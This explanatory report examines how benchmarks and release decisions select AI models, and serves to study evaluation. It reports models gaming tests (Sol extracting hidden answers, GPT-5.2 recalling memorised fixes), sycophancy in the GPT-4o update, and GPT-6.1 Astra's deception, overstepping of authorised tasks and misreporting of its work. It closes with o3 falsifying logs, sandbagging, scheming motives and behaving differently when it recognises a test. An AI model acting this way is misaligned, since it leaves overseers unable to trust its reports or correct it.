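Accuracy alone favours o4-mini, which gave 2 more right answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody had told the models about a penalty and they differ in other ways besides their readiness to guess.

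OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a single accuracy score does not always decide a release. Kalai and colleagues are more concerned with the combined effect of many tests. A developer can discourage a model from opening its replies with "Certainly" by adding one test, because that habit hardly affects other scores. But guessing raises the score on most benchmarks, so one extra test against it would have little effect. The researchers therefore want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong guesses.

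In the last row of the table, a silent model beats both real ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models with an equivalent rule, under which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained more often as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. A developer who adopts such penalties also needs to set a minimum for right answers, or the rule may promote a candidate that refuses nearly everything.

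Moon questions whether models follow the stated rule at all. In tests of 12 checkpoints from four families of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. The wording affected abstention far more than the penalty did, so a candidate's frequent abstentions may not depend on its confidence. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to t, so the finding may not extend beyond small models.

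Penalties also address only some errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are common misconceptions rather than guesses, and that a marking scheme can reject a valid answer that isn't on its list. With a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75), a model loses 4 points for each right answer marked wrong, compared with 1 point without the penalty. If it is right 80% of the time and the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers, it gets credit only 72% of the time. That is below the 75% threshold, so it would score better by abstaining.

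Right-or-wrong rewards have a similar effect during training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), they often make a model's confidence less accurate and its wrong answers more frequent on other kinds of problem. In the paper's alternative, the model states its confidence and the reward subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence reduces the reward by 0.81, and one given with 30% confidence reduces it by 0.09.

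### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in open-source software. The model sees the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests its fix must pass. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that experts had checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set.

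In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. One description covered a single fault, for example, but its tests checked fixes for three.

Such tests favour candidates that remember the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and that models were more likely to pass a problem they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, it recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the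 best published scores had risen in the previous six months, so memory alone could have decided which of two candidates looked better. Tests that require work the task doesn't mention may also favour models that change more than the user asked for.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. A review that used AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. At least 7.7 points of the best score by the first count, or 14.4 by the second, must therefore have come from tasks judged broken.

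Some of those tasks had the opposite fault. Their tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Such tests favour a candidate that stops as soon as its work looks finished. The benchmark can therefore reward memory on some tasks and carelessness on others, and the total score does not separate either from skill.

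Other evidence supports OpenAI's doubts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, the same shortcut that v1 used.

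### Three results from one set of runs

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

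| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks properly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Both assumptions are doubtful. Discarding the attempts leaves too little data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more, and discarding attempts left METR with none by Sol on several of the most informative long tasks.

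How cheating is scored can change which model ranks higher. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's time horizon is below that figure if cheating counts as failure and far above it otherwise. METR considers none of the three values a robust measure of Sol's ability. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

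Counting cheating as failure is the safest of the three treatments for a promotion decision, because it gives the candidate no credit for the exploit. But it may understate what a malicious user could do with the model, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

### Remedies and their costs

Even when a detected exploit counts as a failure, cheating can still pay. Suppose that an exploit always passes unless the developer detects it, which happens with probability d, and that the candidate would solve the task properly with probability h. Exploiting the test then scores 1 − d on average, which is better than honest work whenever

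1 − d > h

On a task that the candidate solves 10% of the time, the developer would have to catch at least 90% of exploits to remove the advantage of cheating. If the developer also deducted one point for each detected exploit, catching 45% would be enough. But a proper solution mistaken for cheating would then lose two points instead of one. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so two candidates need identical instructions for a fair comparison.

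Repairing a test takes much skilled work. To build SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the result still contained at least 82 seriously faulty ones. The choice of problems to check can also introduce bias. OpenAI's second review of the set began with problems that its own model often failed, so it was likely to catch tests that rejected good fixes but miss tests that accepted poor ones. If a developer repairs only the cases its own model fails, that model may gain more than a rival's. After any repair, the developer must also retest the incumbent, because its old score is no longer comparable.

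Inspecting how a candidate reached its score can reveal flaws in the test that nobody thought to look for. The agent in *EvoTrainer* found that about half of the base model's answers to programming-contest problems scored zero for their format, largely because a length limit had cut them off. A test with that limit favours candidates that write short answers, whether or not they program better. Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 20,480 tokens to at least 32,768.

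In a complete run of their system, the agent used about 400 million tokens for planning, analysis and inspection combined. Inspection also depends on traces. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included what it remembered about the missing parameter, but a model that simply wrote the right name would have looked skilful. Planting a candidate with a known exploit would test whether an inspection can catch it.

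Another remedy is to keep the test private. Private problems are harder to memorise, but a developer may still learn what kinds of problem to expect. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public, while the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer does best by training for that list. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. They prove that the resulting loss to the public is at most

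4B · TV

where B is the largest difference that any task can show between two models. TV measures how far the developer's expectations differ from the real importance of the tasks, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The method therefore gives a developer no reason to work on a problem that it never expects in the test.

Drawing more tasks for each random test makes the scores less noisy but reveals more about the collection. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a collection of N tasks, and never corrects its selection, the bound on the loss becomes 4B · kt / (kt + N). No model can be worse than another by more than B on average, so the bound guarantees nothing once kt reaches a third of N. The table assumes 400 tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points between a model's scores on different tasks.

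| Tasks drawn per round | Standard deviation of the score | Rounds before the guarantee is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 133 |
| 4 | 10 points | 33 |
| 16 | 5 points | 8 |

Private tests may work for longer than this, because the bound describes the worst case. Truong and colleagues also show that an evaluator can restore the incentive by continually adding tasks in neglected areas, which user complaints or audits might reveal. In their simulations, based on 48 AI systems' answers to a public benchmark, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator added such tasks, in which case it eventually fell. But new tasks arrive slowly. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

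The theory assumes that a higher score on a task always reflects real improvement on it. Keeping tasks private does not fix a flaw that they all share. In *EvoTrainer*, v1 did not need to know the problems in advance to look up their repairs, and guessing also raises scores on a private test if wrong answers are not penalised.

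## A release decided by user approval and a release stopped by behaviour tests

User approval is harder to correct as a measure than a coding test with a leak, because people who reward a flattering answer often do like it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because trial users had liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too much. In September 2026 the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in behaviour tests.

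### How OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes four kinds of evaluation that the company ran before a release.

| Evaluation | What it covered | Power to block a release | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None stated | Generally good |
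| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Impressions of staff who spent a long time talking to the model | None stated | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Yes | No reported failure |
| Small user trial | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | None stated | Users liked the model |

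Even within the safety category, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Such a test was feasible, since the rival developer Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

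The update combined changes to the model's use of user feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The combined model did well in the offline evaluations and the user trial. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold it based only on the testers' impressions, and chose to launch it.

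The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### What training and the release decision each contributed

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how changes can look harmless individually and still cause this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w in the total reward, the two replies earn

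candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. Suppose three changes each move 12% of the weight to user approval. The candid reply still scores higher after any one or two of them, but all three together raise w to 36%, and the flattering reply then scores higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, and its actual changes were of different kinds. But the example shows why a developer needs to test the combined changes for sycophancy even after approving each one.

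The model already tended to flatter users before the release decision made it available to hundreds of millions of people. That decision relied on much the same evidence that had shaped the model in training. A model that learns to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but there was no set rule for how much their doubts should count.

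The system message may also have caused part of the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The weights and the system message together determine what users see, so a developer has to test them together.

### The version called "HH"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their investigation adds several details to the company's account. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that employees called HH performed best in the user trials. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

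In its account of 2 May, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its trial measures but mentions neither return rates nor rival versions. If the employees are right, the decision involved selection in the strict sense. Training had made HH sycophantic, and the trial may have favoured it over less sycophantic versions. Nobody outside the company can tell how large this effect was, because OpenAI has not published how much the rejected versions flattered their users.

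The accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. According to OpenAI, the hands-on tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. If the team did identify the fault before launch, OpenAI would need both a new sycophancy test and a rule that made its result count in the decision to launch.

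The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the release to a wish to prioritise engagement. That claim is stronger than the reporting supports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics outweighed the team's impressions, and OpenAI says it trusted the positive signals from trial users. Executives could have believed those signals showed a better product.

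The rollback left a milder form of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### User approval as a release measure

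Developers have good reasons to measure what users do. People bring ChatGPT problems that no test set covers, and a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage was controversial when he introduced it in early 2023, because the company had previously judged its work by whether its demonstrations impressed people. A company spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. User feedback also exposed the April fault within two days of the full release, after the offline evaluations had missed it, so a developer who ignored users would have left HH in service for longer.

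But people also return to a product for reasons other than its usefulness. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, their daily visits raise the return rate and so count as a success.

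Averages also conceal serious harm to small groups. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a trial gives a candidate to 100,000 people and the incumbent to another 100,000, and about half of each group return on a given day. The standard error of the difference between the two return rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

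About 70 people in the candidate's group would show such signs. If the candidate drove all of them away, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 points, well within the noise. If it drew them into daily conversations that reinforced their delusions, the rate would rise slightly. A larger trial would reduce the noise, but the harm would still count in the candidate's favour.

Longer trials would help with some faults. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change should penalise flattery that people soon find tiresome, but it would do less about flattery they come to depend on.

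With GPT-5, user measures conflicted with safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that outside researchers found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A release rule based only on return rates could have blocked GPT-5 because of the change that made it safer. User measures are better suited to choosing among candidates that have already met a separate standard for behaviour.

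### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when user trials looked good. This would have reversed the order of priority behind the April decision. The company also said it would:

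- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- give expert testing more weight
- improve its offline evaluations and user trials
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- publish the known limitations of smaller updates

Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Its open questions included who had authorised the April release and what scores the update had needed.

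OpenAI's system cards, its public reports on model safety, answer this only in part. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI had done related research by April 2025 but had not yet built it into its release process. GPT-6 Astra did better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of tests for young users, including emotional reliance. The card also includes a mental health test with simulated users, and an October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists another mental health test, MentalHealthBench.

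However, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has no heading for sycophancy (excessive agreement) in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment (how far a model acts as people intend). OpenAI may measure it under another name, but the headings do not identify a sycophancy test that could have stopped the release.

The evidence is clearer that other kinds of behaviour can now block a model. By September 2026, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before most of its staff could use them as coding agents. OpenAI links its stricter internal controls to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It does not attribute the controls to the GPT-4o episode.

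### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Drawing on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task without asking for further instructions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

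Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work. The reports do not establish who decided to stop the release. They also give no failure rates or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed limit, did worse than the existing model by more than an allowed margin, or was judged inadequate by a committee.

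GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to what OpenAI staff call laziness, which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safe conduct. A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also have more chances to get round restrictions it should respect. A release rule that counted only completed tasks would favour both persistence and getting round restrictions. OpenAI decided that the greater persistence did not make up for the failures.

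The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also set a demanding standard. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, so any failure by a successor would have been a step backwards. But the test covered only some ways of exceeding a task's limits. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

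Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, also relaying the *Journal*, reports that OpenAI planned to keep the rejected candidate's underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. The behaviours that failed the tests could therefore reach users through inherited weights unless the further training removed them. Reusing an expensive model is reasonable, but OpenAI would need new tests of conduct if it trained against the ones the candidate had failed.

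On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg does not report whether GPT-6.2 descends from the withheld model.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a fault that resembles one of GPT-6.1's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. OpenAI released it anyway, so its release rule can't have required a new model to do at least as well as the existing one on every measure.

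A fixed limit could explain both decisions. If, to use invented figures, GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 4% of tasks, GPT-6.1 in 12% and GPT-6.2 in 6%, a limit of 8% would block GPT-6.1 and admit GPT-6.2, while a rule against any increase would block both. Without the real figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard. If OpenAI compares its next candidate with GPT-6.2, the higher rate of omissions will become the new baseline.

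Changes in the tests make comparison harder still. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra lists a test called "Coding Deception" under deceptive interactions with users. The October card for Sol and Luna lists "Blocker Deception" in its place, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A test aimed at hidden obstacles may be better at finding the fault, so part of a rise in recorded failures could come from better measurement. To separate that effect from a real change in behaviour, OpenAI would have to run the same version of the test on all three models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

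### How far the comparison goes

The 2025 and 2026 decisions concerned different faults in different products, 17 months apart, so they are weak evidence that user approval failed and behaviour tests succeeded. By the second decision, OpenAI was under much closer scrutiny because of the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had joined other executives in calling for slower development. The company might have withheld GPT-6.1 for those reasons even if its rules had not changed since 2025. There is also no public evidence that trial users liked GPT-6.1, so it is unclear whether its poor conduct had to outweigh their approval.

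These two cases show that OpenAI has released a model because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts, and has withheld another because of its behaviour, even though it had improved in other ways. They can't show how often either kind of decision occurs. The public heard about them because one model had reached users and the other had a planned launch.

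## Whether rejecting models that fail behaviour tests selects for good conduct

A developer that withholds a model for bad conduct, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, still has to decide how much to trust the next model that passes. That depends partly on whether the developer discards failed models and trains new ones differently, or adjusts the failed models until they pass.

AI safety researchers debated the difference in 2025 using a simple calculation. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend both in and outside tests. A behaviour test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, and the other 82 fail.

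| What the developer does with the 82 failures | Models that pass in the end | Aligned models among them | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards all of them | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Adjusts a tenth, discards the rest | 26.2 | 9.1 | 35% |
| Adjusts half, discards the rest | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Adjusts all of them | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The table is based on the assumption that adjusting a model changes only what the test can detect. A misaligned model may need only a small change in its weights to pass, and training that penalises failure may produce that change before it produces one that makes the model aligned. Passing the test is then no evidence that an adjusted model is aligned, and even a few such models lower the share of aligned models among those that pass.

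Developers can fit candidate models to a test without meaning to. OpenAI reportedly plans to train GPT-6.1's underlying model further, which would fit it to the tests if the same tests guide that training. A developer who discards every model that fails but designs the next one around those failures is also partly fitting candidates to the test.

### What the calculation assumes

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule:

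odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The odds that a candidate is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models are nine times as likely to pass, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the odds after a pass are 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance. Discarding models that fail is of little use when aligned models are very rare or the test is poor.

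A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With two such tests, each as good as the one above, the ratio is 81, and a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. If both tests miss the same misaligned models, passing the second is no further evidence that a model is aligned.

The calculation also treats candidates as independent, but the same people may design them all, using similar data and the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every training idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will get a pass in either case, so the model that passes has only a 10% chance of being aligned. That chance is still 50% if the first model passes, but it falls to 10% if the pass comes after one failure and to about 1% after two.

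In an intermediate case, there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none does. The first model to pass then has an 18% chance of being aligned. Testing raises the share of aligned models from 50% to 90% if half the ideas work, but it can't help if none does. A developer who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier candidates failed.

### When training against the test is better

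By the same formula, training against a test can sometimes be the better choice, because it may produce more aligned models, though it may also make the test less informative. In the example, discarding failures gives a 50% chance of alignment. If training against the test made 60% of candidates aligned, the developer would do better even if every candidate then passed. If aligned models were still three times as likely to pass, the developer would do better as long as training made more than a quarter of candidates aligned.

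Training may have an advantage over rejection because it can start early, when a model may be unable to fake good conduct and pressure to behave well may shape its values before they settle. Later, the same pressure may teach it only to pass the tests. Rejection can also be expensive. With 18% of candidates passing, a developer needs an average of 5.6 complete training runs to get a pass, and there is a 55% chance that the first three all fail. A developer who can't afford a fourth must then adjust a failed model, release one or stop.

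Some tests do harm when developers train on them. Suppose a test penalises models for admitting mistakes. A mostly aligned model that reports its small errors may fail, while a misaligned one that hides its own passes. If 10% of models are aligned and misaligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 5% chance of being aligned, about half the chance with no test.

Neither policy is always better. The disagreement is largely about whether training against a test changes a model's conduct in general or only in the test, and the answer may differ between faults. Developers can train on some tests and keep others for the final decision, which reduces the risk of approving a model that behaves well only in the tests it was trained on. They can also use failures in early runs that need little compute to learn which training ideas to drop, which is more useful than picking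 another idea from the same list.

### Different motives behind the same result

The behavioural selection model, an account of how AI systems acquire their motives, offers an explanation of why some misaligned models pass, which the calculation does not provide. It traces the consequences of actions produced by "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a model drives its behaviour. If an action earns a high reward in training or a good test result, the pattern behind it is more likely to survive and influence the model in use.

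Very different motives can cause the same behaviour. In *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen describes three main families of motives that would do about equally well under selection.

| Family | What it aims at | Why it scores well | Possible conduct in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence over the released model, for its own sake | A high score is the aim or leads directly to it | Finds new ways to obtain reward or influence |
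| Schemers | Some further goal that influence would serve | A model that scores badly won't be released | Weakens human oversight when that serves the goal |
| Kludges | A mixture of narrower habits, such as pleasing the user | The habits happened to earn high scores in training | Repeats the habits, even where they do harm |

A test that all three families pass cannot change their proportions. If 80% of candidates were kludges, 15% fitness-seekers and 5% schemers, the released models would on average have the same mixture. In the Price equation, the covariance between motive and fitness is then zero. The mixture therefore depends on how readily training produces each motive, which some researchers call its prior likelihood. A simple motive may arise more easily than a complicated one, but nobody has measured these likelihoods.

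The account has other gaps. Its three families are not exhaustive, and real training may never find the best-scoring pattern. It also leaves out the possibility that a model might reflect on its own aims and change them in ways that its past rewards don't predict. Its proponents accept that such reflection could be the most important influence. Motives may also change after release if models acquire lasting memory or learn from one another, much as culture shapes people's motives.

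There is some evidence about one of these families. OpenAI ran an experiment to measure whether a model sides with whoever grades it. Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain feature and another authority preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

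If the copies showed the feature in 70% and 40% of their answers, the gap would be 30 points. The researchers measured this gap in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, starting with three neutral features of coding style. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more. This is consistent with a growing tendency to seek reward, but a preference about coding style is weak evidence of what a model would do when more is at stake. The run also included no safety training, so the result may not hold for a released model.

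### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test is less informative if models recognise it, because they may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had grown during part of o3's training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in tests of conduct, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks.

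Alignment-test awareness stayed at zero in tests of ability. However, broader reasoning about how a task is scored or who might be watching, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased in both ability and alignment tests. It increased even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the change. Training may have made the model more inclined to think about tests, but when asked directly, it became no better at telling them from real conversations.

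Models' awareness of being tested affects their conduct. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes experiments on models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

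Apollo also tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called for more realistic tests.

Further training changed o3's conduct differently from test to test. The table compares a late checkpoint from the training run with the model OpenAI released.

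| Test of o3 | Metagaming, late checkpoint and release | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint and release |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly to avoid losing abilities | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model did so well on the log test because it learned to behave well for good reasons or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring. A release rule based on either column would count both as the same improvement.

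Anthropic reports in its 2026 system cards that newer models still show awareness of being tested. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although it improved on most measures of alignment. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and adds that the model did not always express either. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also mentions "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness.

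Researchers look for a model's unspoken awareness of being tested in its internal activations, the numbers it computes. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of awareness in the activations in about 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests. In a count of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, while 9.4% were unclear. Excluding the unclear turns, a reader of the text would have noticed about one in seven of the turns with signs of awareness. Readings of activations can be wrong, so the true proportion is uncertain.

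### Whether release decisions make awareness more common

In theory, rejecting models that fail can favour evaluation awareness. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, if a fifth of the misaligned ones recognise the test and pass because of it, 28% of misaligned candidates pass instead of 10%, and the share of aligned models among those that pass falls from 50% to 26%. If a fifth of the aligned candidates also recognise the test, without any effect on their conduct, models that recognise it make up 20% of all candidates but 58% of those that pass.

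None of the findings above shows this happening. The rise from 2% to 20.6% happened within one training run, before any release decision. Anthropic's comparisons between successive models leave out the rejected candidates, so they can't distinguish the effects of selection from those of transmission.

There is better evidence that training alone can make models aware of being tested. Hobbhahn describes a short training run meant to reduce covert misbehaviour. The researchers removed examples that mentioned being tested, but awareness still increased. However, they were choosing which examples to train on rather than which models to release.

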